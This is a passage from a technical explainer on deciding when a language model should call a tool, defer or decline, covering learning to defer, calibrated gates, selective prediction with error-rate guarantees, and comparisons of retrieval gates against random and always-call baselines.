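Wrong labels cause a different failure, because the second system may be no better than the first. In another test, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 categories, then trained both models on them. Neither model could learn those categories. The confidence gate still called the second model for them, wasting calls, while gates trained on both models' errors avoided those calls and gave higher accuracy over a wide range of call rates. The results were similar on a dataset with real labelling mistakes.

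For a language model, the equivalent might be a question with no settled answer or with a wrong reference answer. The model may be unsure, or the scorer may mark its answer wrong, but a better tool would not raise the score.

A detector can therefore be very good at finding the model's errors and still choose calls badly. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived an identity that splits the advantage of a score over random escalation into two AUROC terms. For one tool, averaging over every possible number of calls gives:

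advantage = *e*₁(1 − *e*₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

Here *e*₁ is the model's error rate without the tool, and AUROC₁ measures how well the score identifies those errors. The error rate with the tool is *e*₂, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score identifies the errors that remain. In the original example, the error rates are 0.30 and 0.17 and the AUROCs are 0.87 and 0.68, so the advantage is 0.052, or 52 right answers per 1,000 questions. With the specialist tool, AUROC₁ is still 0.87, but the advantage falls to 12 per 1,000 because the errors the score identifies are mostly on questions that are also too hard for the tool.

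### Training the gate on both systems' errors

Learning to defer tries to avoid this problem by including the second system's errors in the training. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a version for a classifier that can pass a case to an expert, usually a person. They added a "defer" output to the classifier's list of categories. A function called softmax turns all the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The training loss for each example is:

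loss = −ln(probability of the correct category) − *m* × ln(probability of "defer")

The value of *m* is 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, the classifier can reduce its loss only by giving more probability to the correct category. When the expert was right, giving more probability to "defer" can also reduce the loss.

With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, this training leads to the best rule when deferring carries no penalty: defer if the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's top category. Suppose the expert has an 80% chance of being right and the top category has a 60% chance. The ideal outputs are these chances divided by 1.8, or 0.44 for "defer" and 0.33 for the category, so the system defers.

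Training the classifier and gate together also lets the classifier concentrate on cases that the expert gets wrong. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs in 10 categories, with a simulated expert who knew some categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. Their method was about 1 percentage point more accurate on average than training two confidence scores separately and comparing them. The gain was larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training pictures and an expert who knew five categories, their method got 70.1% right, compared with 62.3% for the separate scores.

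Another test used an expert simulated from real people's answers. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and deferred 48% of the pictures to the expert, while separate scores reached 95.1% and deferred 21%. Each extra deferral therefore added about 0.04 right answers on average. If avoiding a deferral were worth more than that, the separate scores would have been the better choice.

Most developers who add a tool to a large language model will want to leave the model unchanged and train only the gate. This also avoids a problem with joint training, in which including a deferral cost in the training loss can make the classifier itself learn poorly, according to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026).

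The gates that Jitkrittum and colleagues trained for their specialist and noisy-label tests work this way. For one gate, they ran both models on held-out pictures and labelled each picture +1 if only the larger model was right, −1 if only the small one was, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a small neural network to predict this label from the small model's outputs, so the gate could decide without running the larger model. For a language model, running it on the same inputs with and without the tool gives the same kind of label.

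Such gates offered little or no improvement when the larger model was good at everything. They could also memorise their training data. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and even a small gate, with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, did much better on its training pictures than on new ones.

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, repeated this kind of comparison on photographs and medical images. All the methods performed similarly on clean data. With a specialist in skin images, the confidence gate did extremely badly, while the gate trained on +1, 0 and −1 labels did well but varied more between runs. With a specialist in tissue images, the gate trained on those labels failed. Their proposed method trains a gate to distinguish cases that suit the model from cases that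 suit the expert, and it usually ranked first or second in the difficult settings. Because either can fail, developers who train a gate on benefit should keep a confidence gate for comparison.

### Getting usable probabilities

When calls cost money, the gate needs an estimate of how much more likely the second system is to be right, not just which system is better. In Mozannar and Sontag's method, the expert's estimated chance of being right is *d* / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the probability of "defer". In the example above, a *d* of 0.44 correctly gives 0.8. But nothing in the training stops *d* from exceeding 0.5, and a *d* of 0.6 would give an impossible estimate of 150%.

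*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) tested the method with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on half of the categories and guessed on the others. The estimated chance that the expert was right was above 1 for 39.4% of test images. Lowering those values to 1 still left an expected calibration error of 7.6%.

Their one-vs-all version replaces the shared probabilities with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each category and another for whether the expert will be right, each with its own probability between 0 and 1. This reduced the calibration error to 3.0% without lowering accuracy. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) later showed that the impossible values arose because the loss treated "defer" like any other category, not because of softmax.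 That paper's alternative uses softmax for the categories and estimates the expert's accuracy separately.

A gate for a tool can use the same design, with one detector that predicts whether the model's answer would be right without the tool and another that predicts whether it would be right with the tool. Developers can calibrate both detectors, subtract the first estimated chance from the second, and compare the difference with *c*. But the errors in the two estimates can add up. In band B, the gain exceeds the call cost of 0.05 by only 0.08, so an error of 4 points in each estimate could be enough to reverse the decision.

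### Why benefit is harder to predict than need

A need label takes one run of the model, but a benefit label takes two, one with the tool and one without. In the middle of a long task, an agent usually follows only one path, so the second run is missing. *ToolGate* defines the value of a call as the chance of a right final answer if the agent makes the call, minus the chance if the agent skips it. Its training data contain only tasks in which the agent made the call, so it instead counts a call as useful if the call changed the agent's immediate answer from wrong to right and the final answer was also right. This leaves out calls that help only several steps later.

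Even with these imperfect labels, a logistic regression reduced calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per task. Average accuracy changed little when the training and test tasks came from different datasets, and rose by 1.65 percentage points for one model when they came from similar datasets. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding useless calls.

Benefit labels also carry less information. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that, with a fixed model and one expert, the gate learns nothing from cases where both are right or both are wrong. In the example, that excludes 770 of the 1,000 questions. Calling the tool is better for 180 of the remaining questions, and leaving it alone is better for only 50. By contrast, all 1,000 questions help to train a detector of need.

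Benefit is also noisier than need, because it depends on two uncertain answers instead of one. In the example, a question's band explains 48% of the variance in need but only 21% in benefit. Real estimates can be worse, and the benefit predictors that Wu and colleagues trained improved only slightly on the models' own decisions.

One compromise is to estimate *p* for each question but measure *f* and *h* only for broad groups, such as topics or levels of risk. If the tool's errors are unpredictable within a group, the group's average is the best guess for each question in it, so little is lost by using it.

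The harm rate needs the most careful measurement where the model is usually right. In band A, the gain is 0.06*f* − 0.94*h*, so with a fix rate of 60%, even free calls lower accuracy if the harm rate is above 3.8%. The measured rate is 7.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 10%, which is precise enough to justify leaving these questions to the model. In band C, the gain is 0.90*f* − 0.10*h*. The harm rate there could be anywhere from 1% to 32%, but that range changes the gain by only 0.03, so measuring the fix rate is more useful.

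## Selective prediction and limits on the error rate

A threshold based on costs balances right answers against tool calls, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. A company may instead want no more than, say, 10% of its model's answers to be wrong. In selective prediction, a system declines the questions it is likely to get wrong, and the threshold for declining can be based on a limit like this.

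### Risk and coverage

Selective risk is the error rate among the questions the model answers itself:

selective risk = share of all questions the model answers wrongly / coverage

If the model in the 1,000-question example answers only band A, its coverage is 50% and it gives wrong answers to 3% of all questions, so its selective risk is 6%. A risk–coverage curve plots this risk at every level of coverage. The table shows three points on the curve, along with the risk for a perfect detector, which would accept all 700 right answers before any wrong one.

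| Bands answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Risk with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30 | 6% | 0% |
| A and B | 80% | 120 | 15% | 12.5% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 300 | 30% | 30% |

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between the two curves to noisy labels, models too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and practical problems such as a change in the data. Calibrating the scores barely narrows the gap because it rarely changes the ranking.

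The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage. It is about 0.11 for the example detector and 0.05 for a perfect one, an excess of about 0.06. A small excess does not guarantee low risk at low coverage, where a system with a low error limit has to operate.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to use the curve. Developers can limit the risk and maximise coverage, or require a certain coverage and minimise the risk. With risk limited to 10%, the example model could answer 60% of questions: all of band A and 100 questions picked at random from band B. If it had to answer 80%, its risk would be 15%.

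### Declining or deferring

If the gate declines on bands B and C, users get 500 answers, 6% of them wrong, and no answer to the other 500 questions. If it calls the tool on those bands, every question gets an answer, but the tool's errors bring the total error rate to 15.5%, as in the first section. The selective risk is 6% in both cases. It would still be 6% if the tool got 60% of the deferred questions wrong, although the total error rate would then be 33%, worse than the model's 30% without the tool. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about AI agents in companies, likewise argues that the share of cases a system defers can't show whether the system is fit to use, because the outcome also depends on what happens to those cases.

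The model would have answered 230 of the 500 declined questions correctly, so declining makes sense only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The cost calculations in the previous section scored a wrong answer and no answer both as 0, so declining could never have helped. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should decline when the chance of error is above 50%. If the harm is nine times the good, the cut-off is 10%.

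### Choosing a threshold with a margin for luck

The 6% error rate in band A comes from one sample of 500 answers, and the true rate could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm accounts for this uncertainty. It takes a labelled sample, the detector's scores, a target risk, and δ, the acceptable chance that the true risk exceeds the calculated bound. The scores don't need to be calibrated, because the algorithm uses only their order.

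For one threshold fixed in advance, suppose *k* of the *n* accepted answers are wrong. The upper bound on the true risk is the value of *b* that solves:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over *j* from 0 to *k*

The left side is the probability of getting *k* or fewer errors if the true error rate is *b*. With 30 errors in 500 answers (6%) and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8%. A true error rate of 8% would produce 40 errors on average, and 30 or fewer only about 5% of the time. The same observed rate of 6% would give a bound of about 15% with 50 answers and 6.6% with 5,000.

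Trying several thresholds makes a misleading result more likely. If each of ten bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%, and a developer looking for the highest coverage might well choose that one. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ by the number of thresholds their algorithm tries. The algorithm uses a binary search, which takes about log₂ *m* steps for *m* labelled questions, or 10 steps for 1,000. With 10 steps, each bound has a 0.5% chance of being too low, and the bound for band A rises from about 8% to 9.3%.

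With a target of 10%, the search would first try accepting the 500 lowest-risk questions (band A). The bound on their error rate is 9.3%, which is below the target, so the search would next try 750. If the extra 250 questions were typical of band B, about 105 of the 750 answers would be wrong, or 14% even before adding a margin. The search would then go back to 625, and it would finish at a little over 500. The algorithm returns the last threshold it tried along with the bound. Developers should check this bound, because it can be well above the target if the scores rank the answers badly.

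Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on an image classifier that was 93.5% accurate on small photographs in 10 categories. They used about 5,000 photographs to choose the thresholds and another 5,000 to test them, with δ = 0.001. For a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

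Low limits on the error rate require many labelled answers. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% at one fixed threshold, a developer needs at least 299 accepted answers, even if all of them are right.

### Methods for language models

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply the same idea to language models. Many draw on conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use a set of labelled examples, called a calibration set, to limit errors without assuming that the model's scores are accurate. Conformal prediction usually returns a set of answers that probably includes a right one, which is of little help to someone who wants a single answer. The methods below instead return one answer or none.

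*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same binomial bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv but doesn't divide δ. It starts with a strict threshold and loosens it until the bound first exceeds the target. It can reach a threshold that is too risky only if the bound is within the target at the first such threshold, which has a chance of at most δ. The starting threshold must accept enough answers for the bound to meet the target. For a 10% limit and δ = 0.05, that means at least 29 answers, even if they are all right.

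The method accepts fewer answers when labels are scarce. On TriviaQA, with the error rate limited to 15%, Qwen2.5-14B's accepted answers had an average error rate of 12.6% when half the data was used for calibration and 10.2% when only a tenth was. The smaller calibration set led to a wider margin and therefore a stricter threshold.

A less cautious rule comes from Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*. A threshold passes with a limit of α if:

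accepted errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted answers

Band A has 30 errors in 500 answers, so it passes with any limit of at least 6.2%. But the guarantee is weaker because the limit holds on average over many calibration sets and new questions. One unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold with an error rate above the limit. With a 5% limit, the model OpenChat-3.5 had an average error rate of 4.97% over 500 random splits of one question set, so the rate was probably above 5% in many of the splits.

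The choice of rule makes a large difference even with 500 answers. The last row uses Hoeffding's inequality, which *COIN* offers as a simpler alternative to the binomial bound.

| Rule, with δ = 0.05 where it applies | Lowest limit that band A meets |
|---|---|
| *LEC*, on average | 6.2% |
| Binomial bound, one threshold or a scan from the strict end | About 8% |
| Binomial bound, ten thresholds | 9.3% |
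| Hoeffding's inequality, one threshold | 11.5% |

Conformal risk control, a general method, does not directly cover the error rate among accepted answers. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain that its standard proof requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The error rate can rise or fall as more answers are accepted. If 1 of 10 accepted answers is wrong, one more right answer lowers the rate to 9%, while one more wrong answer raises it to 18%. Lin and Dong instead evaluate each threshold by the worst result at that threshold or any stricter one, and their guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. With a limit of 15%, their method kept 46.2% of answers on a set of conversational questions, with an error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% on a set of medical questions, with an error rate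 of 13.8%.

Developers can use the standard method if they count wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. In the example, this share rises from 3% to 12% to 30% as the model answers more bands. But a system that answered only 20 of 1,000 questions and got all 20 wrong would meet a 3% limit on this share.

### What a limit requires

Some limits are impossible to meet without declining many questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a model's error rate is μ and the limit is α, the system must decline at least this share of questions:

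(μ − α) / (1 − α)

For the example model and a limit of 10%, this is 0.20 / 0.90, or 22%. Out of 1,000 answers, even a perfect detector would have to decline about 222 wrong ones, leaving 78 wrong out of 778. The example detector has to decline 40%, so even a perfect ranking would recover less than half of the lost coverage. Recovering the rest would require a better model or a tool.

Kotte tested six open models on eight datasets with several uncertainty scores and error-rate limits of up to 20%. Depending on the bound, only 51 to 80 of 716 combinations had a threshold that passed. None of those exceeded its limit on the test questions in the main run. At a limit of 10%, almost the only combinations that passed were for extracting data into a fixed format, where the error rate was already about 3%.

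All these guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. Kotte also chose thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard tests. The models' error rates on the new datasets were at least 40%, so the models would have had to decline at least a third of the questions to meet the limit.

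A guarantee can hold overall and still fail for some users. A system with a 5% error rate could have a rate of 2% on geography and 30% on medicine if few of its questions were medical. The guarantee also applies only to what the developers count as an error. For open-ended questions, *COIN* mainly counts an answer as right if a text model gives it a similarity score of at least 0.7 against the reference answer. Its guarantee covers errors by that measure, and the true error rate may differ.

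### Confidently wrong answers

A low limit can also be unreachable if the detector gives its lowest risk score to many wrong answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (adapted from medical exams), and used a language model to judge whether the answers were right.

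The table gives the AUROC for three methods, in this order: semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers, a correctness probe that reads the hidden state before the model answers, and a logistic regression that combines the two scores.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884, 0.813, 0.863 | 0.737, 0.669, 0.702 | 0.688, 0.642, 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844, 0.888, 0.910 | 0.717, 0.709, 0.722 | 0.648, 0.671, 0.681 |
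| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752, 0.752, 0.785 | 0.777, 0.746, 0.761 | 0.701, 0.755, 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823, 0.750, 0.796 | 0.811, 0.759, 0.791 | 0.772, 0.569, 0.628 |

For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the probe outperformed semantic entropy (0.888 vs. 0.844). Many of the model's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of almost 0. The probe gave different risk scores to answers with the same entropy, and the wrong answers often had higher scores.

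An entropy threshold can't separate answers that all have an entropy of 0. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have an entropy of 0, and 48 of those 400 are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 400, with an error rate of 12%. To meet a 5% limit on the error rate, the model would have to decline every question.

Phillips and colleagues found an error floor of this kind for Ministral 8B on BioASQ. With the entropy-based scores, the error rate did not fall below 15% unless the system declined nearly every question. Adding the probe lowered the floor. Comparing AUROC alone would have been misleading here, because the combination had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy alone (0.791 compared with 0.811) but a better risk–coverage curve, with an excess area of 0.114 compared with 0.132. When they set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30%, the actual error rate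 missed the target by an average of 6.1 percentage points with the combination and 7.1 with semantic entropy alone.

The evidence for always combining the two scores is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The combination had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in only 5 of the 12 tests. The probe was more useful alongside scores that take less computation. Adding it to the average token probability helped in 10 of 12 tests, and adding it to a semantic entropy probe helped in 9. Developers who lack the compute to sample ten answers would benefit most from adding the probe.

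Each test also used only about 150 questions to set thresholds and 150 to measure results, so even the 0.044 difference for Qwen3 4B could be due to chance. Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest threshold whose observed error rate met the target, with no margin for chance variation, which probably explains some of the missed targets. No score worked well on MedicalQA, where the models got only 17% to 23% of questions right. By Kotte's formula, limiting the error rate to 10% there would require declining about three-quarters of the questions or more. Larger models may also give fewer confidently wrong answers, or different ones.

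### Answer, call the tool, or decline

A system with a tool can combine deferring and declining. If the model's answer looks too risky, the system calls the tool, and it declines only if the new answer also looks too risky. This requires a second detector to score the tool-assisted answer. If the system would decline on all of band C whatever the tool returned, it would be better to skip those calls.

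Suppose the second detector flags 150 of the 500 answers given with the tool in bands B and C, and 90 of those 150 are wrong. The options for the example are then:

| Policy | Tool calls | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, decline B and C | 0 | 500 | 470 | 30 | 6% |
| Answer A, use the tool on B, decline C | 300 | 800 | 719 | 81 | 10.1% |
| Answer A, use the tool on B and C | 500 | 1,000 | 845 | 155 | 15.5% |
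| The same, but decline flagged answers | 500 | 850 | 785 | 65 | 7.6% |

The last policy gives many more right answers than declining on B and C immediately, with only a slightly higher error rate. It has a much lower error rate than using the tool without a second check, but it loses 60 right answers that the detector flagged by mistake.

Developers should set the two thresholds together. With the tool, 17% of answers are wrong across all 1,000 questions, but 25% are wrong among those the gate sends to it, because the gate holds back the easy ones. A second threshold chosen on all the questions would therefore let through too many errors. *LEC* tested this with one language model as the backup for another and found that total error stayed within the limit only when the thresholds were chosen together.

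Pairing a small model with a larger backup does not always allow many more answers than using the larger model alone. *LEC* reports that, with a 5% limit on the error rate, Qwen2.5-3B alone could answer 20.3% of multiple-choice questions and LLaMA-3.1-8B about 33.4%. With LLaMA as Qwen's backup, the pair could answer 33.9%. The main benefit was that the smaller model supplied about half of the accepted answers.

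*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the three-way gate to a model with document retrieval. The gate accepts the model's answer if its uncertainty is below one threshold. Otherwise it retrieves documents and accepts the new answer if its uncertainty is below a second threshold. If neither answer is accepted, it declines. The method chooses the thresholds from a grid of possible pairs, using the binomial distribution to test whether each pair keeps the error rate among all accepted answers below the limit.

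A grid can contain hundreds of pairs. If δ is 5%, dividing it equally among 400 pairs would allow each only a 0.0125% chance of error. The method instead uses part of the calibration data to find a promising pair and assigns it all of δ. If the pair passes a test on the remaining data, the method moves its share of δ to neighbouring pairs with looser thresholds. It finally chooses the passing pair that accepts the most answers.

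Jia and colleagues tested the gate on three sets of factual questions with eight open models. They checked two 3-billion-parameter models more closely on TriviaQA with δ set to 10%, and the error rate exceeded the limit in fewer than 10% of 100 random splits. When the limit was low, setting the thresholds one stage at a time often produced no usable pair. Their method can also limit the share of questions that trigger retrieval, so a company can cap both its tool calls and its error rate.

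## Testing the gate against simple alternatives

A gate can raise accuracy and still be no better than a policy that needs no detector. In the example of 1,000 questions, calling the tool on bands B and C gives 845 right answers, 145 more than the model gets alone. But calling the tool on every question gives 830, so the gate's choices add only 15 right answers and the tool accounts for the other 130.

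### Five comparisons

Developers should compare the gate with never calling the tool, always calling it, and calling it on randomly chosen questions as often as the gate does. In the example, a random call adds 0.13 right answers on average, so 500 of them bring the total to 765. The gate gets 80 more right answers with the same number of calls, and that difference can only come from the detector.

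Another alternative is to let the model itself decide when to call the tool. No formula predicts how well this works, so developers have to run the model to find out. A perfect gate would call the tool only on the 180 questions where the tool turns a wrong answer into a right one. No real gate can do this, but comparing a gate with the perfect one shows how much room for improvement remains.

| Policy | Calls | Right answers |
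|---|---|---|
| Never call | 0 | 700 |
| Random calls | 500 | 765 |
| Always call | 1,000 | 830 |
| Gate (bands B and C) | 500 | 845 |
| Perfect gate | 180 | 880 |

Even if developers choose the threshold on separate questions, the gate's lead over always calling the tool is uncertain. The two policies differ only in band A, where the tool corrects 18 answers and makes 33 correct ones wrong. With so few changed answers, the 95% confidence interval for the gate's lead of 15 correct answers runs from about 1 to 29.

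### Accuracy at every call rate

Each threshold produces a single call rate, and companies with different budgets would choose different thresholds. Developers therefore plot accuracy against the number of calls for every possible threshold. Calling the tool at random gives a straight line from the accuracy of never calling to the accuracy of always calling, and a useful error detector gives a curve above that line.

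| Calls made | Random calls | Gate | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 100 | 713 | 753 | 800 |
| 200 | 726 | 806 | 880 |
| 500 | 765 | 845 | 880 |
| 800 | 804 | 836 | 880 |
| 1,000 | 830 | 830 | 830 |

The gate's curve peaks at 500 calls and then falls, because the remaining calls go to band A. On average, the gate gets 52 more right answers than random calls do, the figure found earlier with Bouchard's formula. A perfect ranking would average 98 more than random calls.

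Research on routing, which means choosing a language model for each question, uses the same kind of curve. *R2-Router* (2026) reports the area under the curve, its highest point, and the lowest cost at which the router matches the most accurate single model. The example gate does well on the last measure, since it matches the accuracy of always calling with about 385 calls instead of 1,000.

Random choice has been surprisingly hard to beat in routing. Wang, White and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions and tasks (*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, 2026). None was more accurate than a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. Their own router, designed to avoid the faults they had found, was still 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than random choice. They conclude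 that a router can add little when the pair of models is good. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) likewise found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

### How much room there is for a gate

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) prove a limit on what a gate can add in *Know Before You Fetch*. Suppose there is no cap on calls, and compare a perfect gate with the better of two policies, never calling and always calling. The gate's advantage equals the number of answers the tool fixes or the number it spoils, whichever is smaller. In the example, the tool fixes 180 answers and spoils 50, so a gate can get at most 50 more answers right than always calling, all by skipping calls that would spoil a correct answer.

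A gate can also help when calls are capped. Even if the tool never does harm, the gate can save them for the questions that need the tool most.

Dong and colleagues measured both kinds of gain in seven settings with about 2,000 questions each. Their gate used the average log-probability of the model's draft answer to choose between zero, one and five retrieved passages. They compared the gate with the best policy that ignored the question and either always used the same number of passages or chose randomly between two numbers.

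The passages came either from a small pool supplied with each question, which usually contained the answer, or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The last four columns give the gate's gain in accuracy over the best simple policy, either when both had the same cap on passages or when both took the same time.

| Questions, model and source | No passages | Five passages | Gain, cap of 0.5 passages | Gain, cap of 2 | Gain at equal time, cap of 0.5 | Gain at equal time, cap of 2 |
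|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 0.541 | 0.841 | +0.075 | +0.011 | −0.061 | −0.030 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 0.237 | 0.659 | +0.054 | +0.002 | −0.162 | −0.033 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 0.147 | 0.308 | +0.021 | 0.000 | −0.062 | −0.004 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 0.541 | 0.555 | +0.037 | +0.051 | +0.031 | +0.044 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 0.237 | 0.323 | +0.029 | +0.006 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
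| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 0.682 | 0.616 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 0.348 | 0.346 | +0.012 | +0.035 | +0.011 | +0.032 |

The gate beat the simple alternatives in every setting when reading was capped at an average of half a passage per question. With a cap of two, it had almost no advantage on the pools, where reading five passages turned only 2% to 4% of all answers from right to wrong. On the pools for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, reading two or three passages for every question worked as well as the gate or better. Wikipedia passages turned 8% to 16% of answers from right to wrong, so there was more harm for the gate to avoid.

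Stricter scoring shrinks some of these gains more than others. The +0.035 for Qwen3-32B falls to +0.006 if an answer has to match the reference exactly. This model wrote longer answers when it had passages to read, and the more lenient scoring accepted any answer that contained the reference. The +0.051 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA hardly changes under the stricter rule.

The gate also worked much better for deciding whether to read anything than for deciding how much to read. Among answers that the first passage changed, low confidence distinguished corrected answers from newly wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.58, close to chance.

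### Counting the detector's own cost

The losses in the table's last two columns come from the time the gate needs to write a draft for every question. If a draft takes time *d*, an answer with the tool takes time *t*, and the gate skips the tool on a share *s* of questions, its average time is *d* + (1 − *s*)*t*. This is less than always calling only if:

*s* > *d* / *t*

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a draft took 107 milliseconds, and retrieving one Wikipedia passage and answering took 132. If a gate requires a draft for every question, it would have to skip retrieval on more than 81% of them to be faster than always retrieving. Retrieval added little time because generating the answer took most of the time in both cases.

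In the example, suppose a draft takes 1 second and an answer with the tool takes 1.5. Always calling the tool would take 1,500 seconds for the 1,000 questions. The gate would take 1,750 seconds, even with half as many calls, because it drafts an answer to every question first. It might still be worthwhile if each call costs money. A detector that reads only the question would avoid most of the extra time, and with a slower tool the drafting time would matter less.

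Timing the whole system is safest, because counting only the calls can be misleading. *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) tested gates that scored the first 20 tokens of a draft. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B got 60.8% of questions exactly right without retrieval and 57.6% when it always retrieved, which added 3.46 seconds per question. With a gate based on token entropy, it got 61.8% and retrieved on only 2.8% of questions, but the gated system still added 0.88 seconds per question. At 3.46 seconds each, the retrievals would account for only about 0.10 seconds of that delay.

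The accuracy results in the same study are more encouraging. On the obscure subjects in PopQA, the model answered 20.0% of questions correctly without retrieval and 14.6% when it always retrieved. With the best gate, it retrieved on 12.4% of questions and answered 23.0% correctly. Random retrieval at the same rate would have given an accuracy of about 19.3%.

### A comparison of 35 methods

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of gates for retrieval. It compares 35 methods on six question sets, using 500 questions from each and one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Eight are complete retrieval systems from recent papers, including the one by Jiang and colleagues that searches when a token has a low probability. The other 27 are uncertainty scores, such as semantic entropy and P(True), each with a simple classifier that uses the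 score to decide whether to retrieve.

The table shows the results for maximum entropy, one of the best scores, which is the entropy of the answer's most uncertain token. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer. The column for random retrieval gives the accuracy expected from retrieving at random as often as the gate does, calculated by linear interpolation between never and always retrieving. The last three sets contain multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts.

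| Question set | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Random retrieval | Maximum-entropy gate | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.446 | 0.496 | 0.483 | 0.506 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.22 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.318 | 0.374 | 0.371 | 0.376 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 0.286 | 0.410 | 0.409 | 0.414 | 0.99 |
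| MuSiQue | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |

The gate was selective only on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On the other datasets, it retrieved for almost every question, so its results could hardly differ from those of always retrieving. On MuSiQue, it retrieved for every question, although never retrieving would have done slightly better.

Even the TriviaQA result is weak evidence. The gate beat never retrieving by 0.014, or 7 questions out of 500, while the standard deviation of each accuracy figure is about 0.02. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tried five kinds of classifier for each score and reported the best, which probably makes the gates look a little better than they are.

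The complete systems did better on multi-hop questions, but mostly because they could search more than once. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DRAGIN scored 0.456 with 2.9 retrievals and 5.8 language model calls per question. IRCoT, which keeps searching until its reasoning reaches an answer, scored 0.454 with 4.4 retrievals. Some systems used far more computation for little benefit. One version of Rowen, which checks whether answers agree across languages and models, made 53 language model calls per TriviaQA question and scored 0.656.

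The reported number of model calls seems too low for some of the simple gates. Lexical similarity, which measures how much several sampled answers resemble each other, is listed at 1.6 calls per question on Natural Questions. This covers one draft plus an average of 0.58 answers with retrieved text, so it seems to leave out the extra samples. The count for maximum entropy is fair because that gate needs only one draft.

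### Accuracy and knowledge of errors

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted whether the model's answer without retrieval would be right. DRAGIN had the highest accuracy of any method on TriviaQA, at 0.666, but its AUROC for predicting the model's errors was 0.52, barely better than guessing. It retrieved at least once for every question, so its accuracy can't have come from skipping retrieval when it was unnecessary.

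SeaKR, which reads the model's internal states, had the opposite problem. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.78, the highest in the comparison, but its threshold was so low that it also retrieved for every question.

Across all methods, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of −0.02, but the complete systems also differ in how they search and how often, so this does not show that detector quality is irrelevant. Among the 27 uncertainty scores, which shared the same retrieval system, the rankings by accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.65. Developers should report both, since high accuracy may come from the tool and a high AUROC may not affect the calls.

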